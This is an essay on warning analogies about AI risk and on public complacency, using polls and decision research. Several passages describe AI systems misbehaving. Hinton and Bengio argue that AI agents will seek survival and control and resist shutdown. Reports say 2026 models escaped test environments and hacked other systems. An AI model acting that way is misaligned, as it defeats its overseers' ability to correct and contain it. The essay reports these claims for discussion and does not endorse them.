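# Public complacency about long-term technological risk and the use of warning analogies

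## What a warning analogy is and how to judge one

A warning analogy is a comparison between a feared future event and a more familiar or vivid one, made to show that people should act now. Scientists and writers who think a future technology could be catastrophic have compared it to an alien fleet on its way to Earth, an incoming asteroid, a room filling with smoke and the weeks before a pandemic. Most recent examples concern artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these analogies reflect a belief that the public is complacent, meaning that people do less about the risk than their own beliefs would justify.

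Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, uses one of the shortest warning analogies. In an April 2025 interview, reported in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he compared humanity to somebody with a "really cute tiger cub". He said the owner should worry unless they can be very sure that the cub will not want to kill them when it grows up.

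The source of such a comparison is its familiar side, here the owner and the cub. The target is whatever the speaker wants to explain, here people and the AI systems they are building. Hinton carries over, or maps, only a few features: the creature is appealing and manageable now, it is growing, it will end up stronger than its keeper, and its behaviour when young is a poor guide to its behaviour as an adult. He concludes that the time to worry is before it has grown. The tiger's stripes and whiskers are not part of the mapping. It is less clear whether its appetite for prey is, and the argument depends a good deal on the answer.

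### How analogical arguments work

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the basic form of an argument by analogy. The source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and nobody has found a general rule that separates good analogical arguments from bad ones. Counting resemblances does not work. For example, "has the same colour as", applied to swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with", applied to line segments, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

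In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set such arguments out as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Each row shows a similarity or difference between the two, and each column shows how the features on that side are linked, above all causally. Three terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes describe how the two sides compare. The positive analogy is the set of features they are known to share, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is the set of source features that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The argument's conclusion is always about a feature in the neutral analogy.

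| Tiger cub (source) | AI (target) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Appealing, and manageable while small | Useful, and people can still retrain it or shut it down | Positive, roughly |
| Grows by nature | Grows because companies build larger and better systems | Negative |
| Becomes stronger than its keeper | Becomes more capable than people | Neutral; Hinton expects it |
| May kill its keeper when grown | May turn on people | Neutral; the conclusion |

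Besides resemblance, Hesse required that the links within the source be causal and that no feature essential to them turn out to be missing from the target. Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a flowing fluid, and on Hesse's account the analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved. Bartha considers these conditions too strict, because which features are essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. His qualification lets us define a disanalogy as a difference between source and target that matters to that conclusion.

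In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) explained how people interpret analogies by distinguishing attributes, which belong to one thing (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between things (the planet revolves around the sun). People who hear that an atom is like the solar system drop the attributes and keep some of the relations. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the nucleus and the electron, because mass belongs to a connected system with force, distance and motion, and temperature does not. Gentner called this preference for connected systems the systematicity principle. She called a comparison based only on looks, such as a sunflower and the sun, a "mere appearance" match, which has little power to explain anything. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) still defines analogy as the same system of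 relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike.

The tiger cub analogy is easy to follow because it is systematic, with growth, strength and loss of control forming a connected chain. That does not make its conclusion true, and neither does a close match between the two things compared. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which resemble the frozen Mars of today more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But life was more likely on the warmer Mars, because cold hinders life.

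Bartha's own test has two parts. First, the shared features must be clearly connected, within the source, to the further feature that the argument projects onto the target. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy. Being a grown tiger is connected with killing a keeper because tigers are predators, and people have long experience of what adult tigers do. AI systems have no predatory ancestry, and Hinton expects trouble from them for a different reason. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports a speech he gave in Shanghai in July 2025, in which he argued that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them, and will seek more control to do so. Whether or not this argument is right, it does not depend on the tiger analogy.

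Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, ran into the same problem in an interview for the World Economic Forum. He compared training an AI to raising a cute baby tiger, when you don't know whether it will grow up dangerous or friendly. His host, Robin Pomeroy, answered that you could be pretty sure it would be dangerous. This reply identified the main disanalogy, since people know what adult tigers are like but don't yet know what a fully developed AI is like. Bengio then dropped the tiger and argued that almost every entity wants to preserve itself, whereas people will want to shut AI systems down to replace them with better ones.

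### Explaining, testing consistency and giving evidence

How much that difference matters depends on why the speaker is using the analogy. Some speakers use an analogy only to explain. The tiger cub analogy illustrates that being harmless now is weak evidence of being harmless later, and Hinton offered it as a way to understand the problem "emotionally".

Other analogies test whether someone's principles are consistent. In October 2026, Hinton objected to letting AI companies regulate themselves. He asked whether tobacco companies should have been allowed to design the warnings on cigarette packets, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*. Anyone who would refuse the tobacco companies but trust the AI companies has to name a relevant difference between them, and this challenge doesn't depend on a prediction about AI. The philosopher Trudy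 Govier calls such arguments a priori analogies. Her main example, according to *Arguments By Analogy (And What We Can Learn About Them From Aristotle)* (2014), is Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of a violinist who depends on another person's body for life support. The argument doesn't require such a violinist to exist. *A Defense of Non-deductive Reconstructions of Analogical Arguments* reconstructs it as starting from a principle that readers accept in the story and reaching a conclusion about pregnancy after rape that they must also accept to be consistent.

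An analogy used as evidence has to meet a stricter standard. Govier's example is the argument that citizens could abolish war because citizens abolished slavery. The facts of the earlier case matter here because they are used to support a prediction. Govier warns that such reasoning is typically a hasty generalisation from a single case.

An analogy can explain a claim and test whether people's views are consistent without being evidence for the claim. In the interview with the tobacco question, Hinton also said that if you were told a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, you would not get on. This helps explain his view, because he wants people to hear his numbers as "a serious risk" and not as a prediction of doom. It also tests consistency, because anyone who would refuse the bus but not worry about a 10% chance of human extinction should be able to explain the difference. But the analogy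 assumes the 10% and gives no reason to think the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in ten rather than one in ten million. Hinton has put the chance that AI will take over at 10% to 20%, and Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports that he called that figure a "wild guess" in the tiger-cub interview. A reader who thinks the guess is far too high can still agree with him about the bus. Matthew Barnett, a critic of most AI risk analogies, objects to treating this kind of illustration as evidence.

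An analogy can also give a more modest kind of support. Bartha separates the claim that something is probable from the claim that it is plausible enough to investigate. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected the argument because people knew too little about the planets. Susan Stebbing later found it suggestive because Reid had claimed so little. The warning "You should worry" is closer to Reid's cautious conclusion than to a forecast, and the tiger cub analogy can support a claim of about that strength.

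### Intuition pumps

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called stories built to produce this sort of reaction "intuition pumps." He introduced the term in 1980 in a reply to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following written rules. Readers are supposed to take this as proof that a computer running a program understands nothing. Dennett recalls in Brockman's *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"* (1996) that he first used the term derogatorily, and says that such devices are stories, not arguments. But he thought they were fine if people used them correctly, and he liked making them himself.

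Dennett took his test for a good intuition pump from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who recommended turning all the story's "knobs", or changing its details, to see whether it still produces the same intuition. If the intuition disappears when a detail that shouldn't matter is changed, that detail was producing it. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* lists five knobs that Hofstadter and Dennett turned on the Chinese Room, including the size of the system and the speed at which the person inside works. Some stories pass this test, but Dennett calls others "boom crutches" in *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps* because they explode in the user's face.

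The tiger cub has an obvious knob, the species. Put a Labrador puppy in its place and the animal still grows, still ends up with jaws that could injure its owner and still cannot promise anything about its adult character, but most of the fear goes. Bengio's other comparison, to raising a child, keeps even more of the structure, since children do outgrow their parents' control. So the alarm comes mainly from what listeners already know about adult tigers, which is the one thing that nobody can transfer to AI without further argument. (How strongly real audiences react is a separate matter, which experimenters can measure.)

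Changing an analogy's details enough produces a counter-analogy, a rival comparison for the same target that supports a different conclusion. Hinton himself offered one in Toronto in 2026. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, he proposed that people think of AIs as mothers and of themselves as babies, because a baby is a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one. The gap in ability is as wide as before, but the stronger party now cares about the weaker. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who shared a panel with Hinton in August 2026, preferred to call AI a tool and every tool a double-edged sword (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). Because a sword, unlike a tiger, has no aims of its own, anyone who accepts one of these pictures has already taken a side on whether advanced AI will have aims, which is a large part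 of what the two camps disagree about.

### Why these risks attract analogies

An insurer can estimate how often buses crash by counting past crashes. Many of the dangers that prompt warning analogies have no such reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which to estimate how often something happens. The usual AI warning concerns superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Hinton thinks superintelligence could arrive within 20 years, while the researcher Tim Dettmers doubts the whole argument because computing infrastructure may reach physical limits first. The warning describes an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

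Nobody can build up experience of an event like that. Hinton told his interviewer in October 2026 that there is no second chance if AI takes over. He has also said that "nobody really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years. Low probability adds to the difficulty, since people would see a long quiet period whether the yearly risk were one in a thousand or zero. People who want to discuss such an event therefore compare it to something that has happened, or that they can at least picture.

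Using analogies when direct evidence is lacking is reasonable up to a point. Archaeologists interpret marks on ancient Peruvian pots by asking what living potters use similar marks for, and they may have no other way to find out. But one of the standard guidelines Bartha lists is that an analogy is weaker the less we know about the two domains. People turn to analogies about unprecedented technologies because they know little about them, and this lack of knowledge also limits what the analogies can prove.

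### Arrival time, preparation time and two kinds of delay

Most warning analogies also rest on an assumption about time, often an unstated one. *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (Bostrom, 2014), which opens the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates this. A flock of sparrows decides that life would be easier with an owl to help build nests, look after the old and the young, and watch for the cat. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should learn to tame owls before bringing one home. The elder, Pastus, replies that taming sounds very hard and finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with the egg. The flock flies off, but two or three birds stay behind to work on taming, afraid that the others will return before they have finished.

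The arrival time is the time until the feared event or technology comes, which here means until the flock returns with an egg and the egg becomes an owl. The preparation time is how long effective precautions take from start to finish. If arrival is A years away, preparation takes P years and the sparrows wait W years before they begin, they are ready in time only if W + P is no greater than A. A distant arrival is therefore not enough reason to relax. A danger 30 years away that takes 25 years to prepare for leaves 5 years of slack, while one 10 years away that takes 2 years to prepare for leaves 8. Both times are usually uncertain, so the main concern is that the danger will arrive early and preparation will be slow. Someone who looks only at the average arrival date can miss this possibility.

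"Delay" can mean delaying preparation, as Pastus plans to do, which raises W, or delaying the dangerous technology itself, which raises A. Scronkfinkle wants the second kind of delay, until the flock knows how to tame an owl. Sparrows who delay the owl go without its help in the meantime, while sparrows who delay the taming research may avoid wasted effort but use up their margin. A speaker can favour either kind of delay without the other. Hinton has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which would delay the technology, but in Toronto he described more powerful AI as inevitable, and on that view everything depends on preparation.

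Bostrom grants that Pastus has a point, since the birds who stay behind find taming exceedingly difficult, especially without an owl to practise on. Preparation may take less time as the technology comes closer and there is something real to study. This has partly happened with AI. According to Egan, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that some of their models had escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems. Researchers now have misbehaving systems to examine, but less time left to prepare than they had in 2014.

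### The questions to put to each case

A difference between the two cases in an analogy can strengthen a warning, although critics often treat it as a refutation. Hinton said in Shanghai that a tiger's owner can either train the animal or get rid of it, but that there is no way to get rid of AI. If that is true, people are worse placed than the tiger's owner and have more reason to prepare early. According to Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, Hinton added in Tenerife in October 2026 that getting rid of AI is not an option because its benefits are too great. Those benefits mean that people would give up more by holding the technology back, but they don't change the case for early precautions. Engineers train AI systems, while nobody designs a tiger, and this difference is a reason for less alarm, provided that the training works.

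Four questions bring these matters out for any warning analogy:

- What does the speaker map from the source to the target?
- What does the speaker assume about arrival time and preparation time, and which of the two delays is at issue?
- What is the main disanalogy?
- Which way does it cut, towards more urgency or less?

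## Whether the public is complacent, and why it might be

People who use warning analogies usually assume that their listeners are doing too little about the danger. Polls can test part of that assumption, as long as we distinguish concern from salience. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a risk, while salience is how high the issue ranks when they say which problems matter most. In the United States in 2026, concern about an AI catastrophe was widespread but its salience was low.

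### How many people worry

Four American polls from 2026 show how much the public's apparent complacency depends on the question asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-September survey on threats to human survival. Earlier that month, the London research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults how great a risk AI poses to humanity, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) lists their answers. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* covers a March question about technology in general. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran around the start of June.

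| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Public First, in The Blaze | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

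Someone who is "somewhat concerned" about what AI "could potentially" do has committed to much less than someone who thinks extinction is likely. How the question is worded may also inflate the figures. One commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the common phrasing "How concerned, if at all, are you" probably biases the answers.

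The September polls also followed unusually alarming news. A researcher had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger had put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Since 2023, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

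People who say they are worried may not fear the same thing as Hinton. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry that people will use the models to harm others.

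Most people polled want AI to be developed more slowly, so it would be wrong to call them untroubled. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Some 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The Straits Times reports that Reuters and Ipsos found 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

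### Where AI ranks among other problems

However, AI ranks well below the economy in surveys about priorities. In the autumn, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote in the November congressional elections, compared with 84% for the economy, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues. An AP-NORC survey in October found 35% for AI and 85% for the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

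Respondents in those surveys could call several issues important, but AI falls much further down the list when people have to choose. In The Argument's poll, only 6% put it among their top two issues. Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and its *Most Important Problem* table for autumn 2026 shows 1% naming the advancement of computers and technology, the category closest to AI.

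The pattern predates the 2026 news and extends beyond the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. In this survey and others the paper cites, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Similar shares worried about AI's effect on relationships (60%) and jobs (57%), and only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity.

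The Seismic Foundation, the nonprofit that ran the survey, wants the public to mobilise. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), its report, presents the results as a guide to the five groups closest to civic action. The foundation therefore has a reason to stress both the worry and the lack of action, although pollsters with no such aim have found a similar gap between the two. Search data show a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through several years of prominent warnings, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots spread in August 2025.

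One large survey conflicts with the finding of low salience. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). The five-year horizon may explain much of the difference, because a voter can expect AI to be one of the main problems of 2031 and still name grocery prices as the main problem today.

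None of these rankings alone shows complacency, because people who think an AI catastrophe is possible but very unlikely may be consistent in ranking it low. A better test compares each person's belief about the risk with their priorities, and Jain gives figures that allow this. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, and 25% thought so but did not put AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, so about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely gave AI a high priority, compared with 6% of voters in general. Rounding makes the exact fraction uncertain, but believing extinction was likely seems to have had little effect on how voters ranked AI.

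### Why some Americans reject the extinction statement

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* recruited a new online sample of 1,101 people and sorted the written reasons of the 342 who disagreed.

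The most common reason, given in 36% of the answers, was that other problems matter more, and climate change came up often. In 23.4% of the answers, people denied that AI would cause extinction, and in 21.6% they wrote that AI was not a threat yet. Smaller groups thought that people would always control AI (8.8%) or pointed to its benefits (8.8%). Only 2.9% dismissed the danger as science fiction.

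The "not yet" answers bear most directly on warning analogies. One person wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". Another remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. It struck the researchers that many respondents took the absence of a present danger as enough to show that nobody needs to act now. That follows only if preparing for the danger would take less time than the danger will take to arrive. The respondents may have believed this, but few wrote it. The comments date from 2023, and "not yet" has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company.

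Many respondents objected more to the statement's comparison than to concern about AI. They wrote that AI was nowhere near as bad as nuclear war, and some of them might still have supported regulation. A speaker who compares a new danger to a famous one invites the audience to rank the two, and the audience may judge the new one less serious. The study acknowledges that its sample was small and did not represent the country, and that people's stated reasons may be rationalisations of a view they hold on other grounds.

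### Action on data centres

The same public has acted quickly against the data centres that run AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that they sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

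In June, 57% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that they would oppose a data centre in their community, and 77% worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, according to BOE Report's *Americans wary of AI-driven data center boom, Reuters/Ipsos poll shows* (2026). By September, opposition in the Quinnipiac survey had reached 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Residents of Memphis, where Elon Musk's xAI runs a very large data centre called Colossus, have held many meetings about pollution and electricity prices, and a Democratic state legislator built his campaign for Congress around the issue, according to The National's *Will Trump's data centre reckoning boost Democrats in the midterms?* (2026).

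Data centres and superintelligence differ in more than how near their harms are, so stronger opposition to data centres does not show that people ignore remote harms. A town that rejects a data centre avoids the noise and the bills, and it gives up little, since people elsewhere get most of the benefits. Its residents can also act through a zoning board or a ballot, whereas no ballot in November offered voters a choice about superintelligence. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, as saying that AI faces "a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". When a project has an address, people can easily picture the harm, but they also know where to object.

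The votes also show that a national ranking can reveal little about behaviour, since data-centre construction ranked near the bottom of voters' concerns but was still the issue behind dozens of local victories. In Gallup's October survey of registered voters, 30% called it extremely important to their vote for Congress. Climate change came last of the 11 issues at 29%, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

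### Psychological explanations

Psychologists and economists have proposed several reasons why people neglect remote dangers. Most of their evidence comes from gambling tasks, natural hazards and climate change, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation.

In 1977 Paul Slovic and colleagues published experiments in which participants could buy insurance against losses of different sizes. The researchers held the expected loss (probability times amount) constant. For instance, a 10% chance of losing $100 and a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000 both have an expected loss of $10. Anyone who dislikes risk should be more willing to insure against the rare large loss, because it would hurt far more. But participants more often insured against the likely small one. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people treat probabilities below some threshold as zero.

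Later experiments have left the original finding in dispute. In 1993 Gary McClelland and colleagues found that some people would pay nothing to insure against an unlikely loss, while others would pay far more than the expected loss. In 2009 Susan Laury and colleagues reran the comparison with real money and tighter controls, and their participants bought more insurance against the rare losses. Even if the original finding holds, it would explain complacency only among people who think an AI catastrophe very unlikely, and not among the quarter of American voters who think extinction likely and still rank AI low.

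Elke Weber explains complacency by how people learn about a risk. In a 2004 experiment she ran with Ralph Hertwig and others, some participants read the odds of a gamble and others learned them by pressing buttons and watching the outcomes. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss, which works like an insurance premium, was chosen by 64% of those who read the odds but only 28% of those who learned from experience. Rare events often don't occur in a short run of trials, and people who haven't seen one tend to act as if it won't happen.

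Many laboratories have replicated this gap between description and experience, although its size depends on the gambles. In 2006 Weber used it to explain why global warming did not frighten most people, who knew about it from statistics but had little cause for alarm in their own experience of the weather. The explanation is harder to apply to AI because nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. People know of it only by description, and in the laboratory people give rare events more weight when they learn about them that way. The explanation works only if everyday experience of harmless or clumsy AI outweighs the descriptions, as it apparently did for the person with Siri.

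Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther, two researchers on decisions about risk, wrote *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017) to explain why people prepare badly for disasters. They list six biases:

- myopia, or planning over too short a period;
- amnesia, or forgetting past disasters;
- optimism about one's own chances;
- inertia, or keeping to the default when unsure;
- simplification, or attending to only some of the relevant facts;
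- herding, or copying what other people do.

The list of biases draws on many separate studies, so one failed replication would not discredit it. Short planning horizons and inertia are well documented. Amnesia cannot explain much about AI, because there is no past AI catastrophe to forget. Herding belongs with research on how other people's calm keeps bystanders silent. Some writers add a tendency to misjudge exponential growth. With so many biases to choose from, planners and scientists can easily explain any failure to prepare after it has happened, so the list is more useful as a planning checklist than as a scientific theory.

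The closest match to the pattern in the AI polls is a hurricane study by Meyer and colleagues, who telephoned residents of the American coast as storms approached in 2012, including Hurricane Sandy. Residents overestimated the chance that hurricane-force winds would reach their homes, but they still prepared too little, partly because they underestimated the damage and thought more about wind than water. Making them more alarmed about the chance of a storm would not have corrected either mistake.

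Another explanation is psychological distance, the feeling that an event is far away in time or place, will happen to other people, or is hypothetical. If distance causes neglect, making the danger feel closer should raise concern. Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, tested this for climate change. Some participants imagined a specific episode in which they personally suffered from flooding or extreme temperatures, while others thought about such events in general terms. The vivid exercise did not make people rate the risk higher, even for flooding, which Bø and Wolff had chosen because people find it harder to picture in their own lives. Yet in the pilot study, with 840 tourists in Bergen, people who found a climate risk easier to imagine also rated it as greater, perhaps because people find it easy to imagine what they already fear.

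Other evidence has also weakened the claim that psychological distance explains public inaction. Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues argued in 2023 that most people already see climate change as happening here and now. In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the wider literature on psychological distance and concluded that selective publication had greatly exaggerated its effects.

Trippenbach and colleagues put more weight on people's wish to avoid thinking about death. They cite terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death lead people to defend their self-esteem and their existing worldview, and they infer that people will dismiss a warning of extinction for the same reason. In the best-known early experiment, in 1989, judges who had just written about their own deaths set a much higher bail for an alleged prostitute than other judges did. In 2022 Many Labs 4,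 a joint project of 17 laboratories, failed to replicate another classic finding, even where the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Defenders of the theory disputed the project's data analysis.

The idea that people avoid warnings about AI because they avoid thinking about death is the most doubtful of the explanations. Judges who set higher bail after being reminded of death were not avoiding a message about it, so even if that finding is sound, it would not directly support the claim about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were willing to say they were concerned about human survival. Extinction was the weakest theme in Seismic's own message test, which could reflect avoidance of death but could also reflect disbelief.

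### Whether giving AI a low priority is a mistake

All these explanations assume that people are making an error. Some people may instead be worried but see nothing they can do. In December 2025, 66% of American adults had little or no confidence that the government would make progress on the country's important problems in the coming year, according to WTOP News' *These are Americans' biggest priorities for the government in 2026* (2025). Respondents in the Seismic survey described AI as something that happens to them. One voter's effort will almost certainly not change what AI companies do, and if it does, everyone benefits whether or not they helped, so even someone who is seriously worried may not act. The data-centre votes fit this explanation, since people acted once they had a way to do so.

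Powerlessness does not explain everything, however. Even people who feel powerless can tell a pollster that AI is one of the two most important issues, but 94% of voters in The Argument's poll did not. Some of them may have thought the question was about what politicians can fix.

Others may doubt the people giving the warnings. Experts disagree about AI catastrophe, and the public has no easy way to judge between them. Many of the loudest warnings come from people who sell the technology. Three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. For *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the polling firm Engagious told respondents that they should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Respondents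 supported the six AI policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so people can favour precautions without accepting the argument usually made for them.

People can also reasonably put other problems ahead of AI. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very concerned about the price of food and consumer goods in October 2026, while half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. The economy, work, governance and safety were the leading answers across 107 countries in Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026). A family that cannot pay for groceries has a certain and immediate problem. People can rank AI lower and still want the government to deal with it, because a government can work on more than one problem at a time.

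The charge of complacency is therefore strongest against the quarter of voters who expect AI to cause human extinction but leave it out of their top two issues. Doubt about experts cannot excuse them, since they already accept the conclusion. Some may feel powerless, and some may have overstated their belief. Jain mentions no date in describing the question, so others may think the danger is far off. A voter can sensibly worry about rent first if they expect AI to end humanity in 300 years, but not easily if they expect it in 15. Pollsters could tell these voters apart by asking when they expect the danger and how long they think precautions would take.

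## The message from arriving aliens

In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a short article about AI in the Huffington Post. They asked readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent a text message saying it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that people would probably not reply, "OK, call us when you get here", and leave the lights on, but that this was more or less what was happening with AI.

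The article accused experts of complacency as much as it did the public. The version printed in The Independent in May, *Stephen Hawking*, says that little serious research on the problem was going on outside nonprofit institutes, and names four of them. One of the four, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, announced the article under the title *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*.

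### How the arrival date moved

Two years later, in the TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris credited the comparison to Russell and had the aliens tell humanity to get ready for their arrival in 50 years. Harris was answering AI researchers who told the public not to worry because superintelligence was 50 or 100 years away. He called this a "total non sequitur", since nobody knows how long it will take to create the conditions for building it safely.

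Russell turned the message into an email in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In Time's retelling, the aliens write that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and they receive an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. In 2023, Russell told the magazine that "humanity returned to the office" at the end of March, referring to an open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. More than 30,000 people, including Russell, had signed it.

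Other speakers have described aliens arriving sooner. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said in September 2023 that people would be terrified to hear that an alien species was coming in five years, according to Fortune (2023). He said the aliens might be nice and might cure cancer, but they would take away people's power to control the world. In May 2023, Hinton told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't quite realised it "because they speak very good English".

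By 2025 the aliens in Hinton's analogy were again in space, now as an invasion fleet. According to the notes to an episode of the podcast Keen On America, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, he thinks people should be as concerned as if they had spotted such a fleet through a telescope. The notes also include his forecast that superintelligence will come within 5 to 20 years.

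| Year | Speaker | Time until arrival | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Hawking and colleagues | "A few decades" | Around the 2040s |
| 2016 | Harris | 50 years | 2066 |
| 2019 | Russell | 30 to 50 years | 2049 to 2069 |
| 2023 | Harari | 5 years | 2028 |
| 2025 | Hinton | 5 to 20 years (his forecast for superintelligence) | 2030 to 2045 |

A fleet on Harris's timetable would still be 40 years away. In October 2026 Hinton told The Guardian that people would find out within a decade whether they could manage the risks of AI, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*. Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) reports that in the same interview he gave society only a couple of years to adapt.

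Forecasts of AI have shortened, but the arrival times in the alien stories were never careful forecasts. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a 2020 review by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes Russell's 2019 estimate of about eighty years, which Russell called considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. His aliens were therefore due several decades before he expected the machines.

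The purpose of the comparison changed along with the date. Harris was talking to people who accepted that superintelligence would come but thought it too remote to matter. Hinton is mostly talking to people who do not believe that AI systems are agents at all, and he calls the systems aliens to insist that they are. In the abstract of his MIT talk *Living with Alien Beings*, he promises to speculate on why the public is not more scared, and attacks the "crazy idea" that language models are "just stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together by probability without understanding them.

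### The argument in premises

Without the jokes, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a superior civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, people should start preparing at once.
2. The arrival of superintelligent AI is similar in the respects that make it right to prepare.
3. So people should start preparing for superintelligent AI at once.

The question in the 2014 article is what people would do, but the argument depends on what they should do. The first premise is doubtful as a prediction, given how poorly coastal residents prepared for Hurricane Sandy when it was only days away. Governments might well hold a summit about the aliens and then return to routine business. But even someone who expects this response would probably agree that it would be foolish, which is enough for the analogy to work as a test of consistency.

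Harris's talk also contains a reason to doubt that the alien story will move people. He complained that audiences enjoy hearing about AI catastrophe, as they never would a famine, because "death by science fiction" is fun. An alien mothership is also science fiction, so listeners who are entertained by AI catastrophe may find the alien story even more entertaining.

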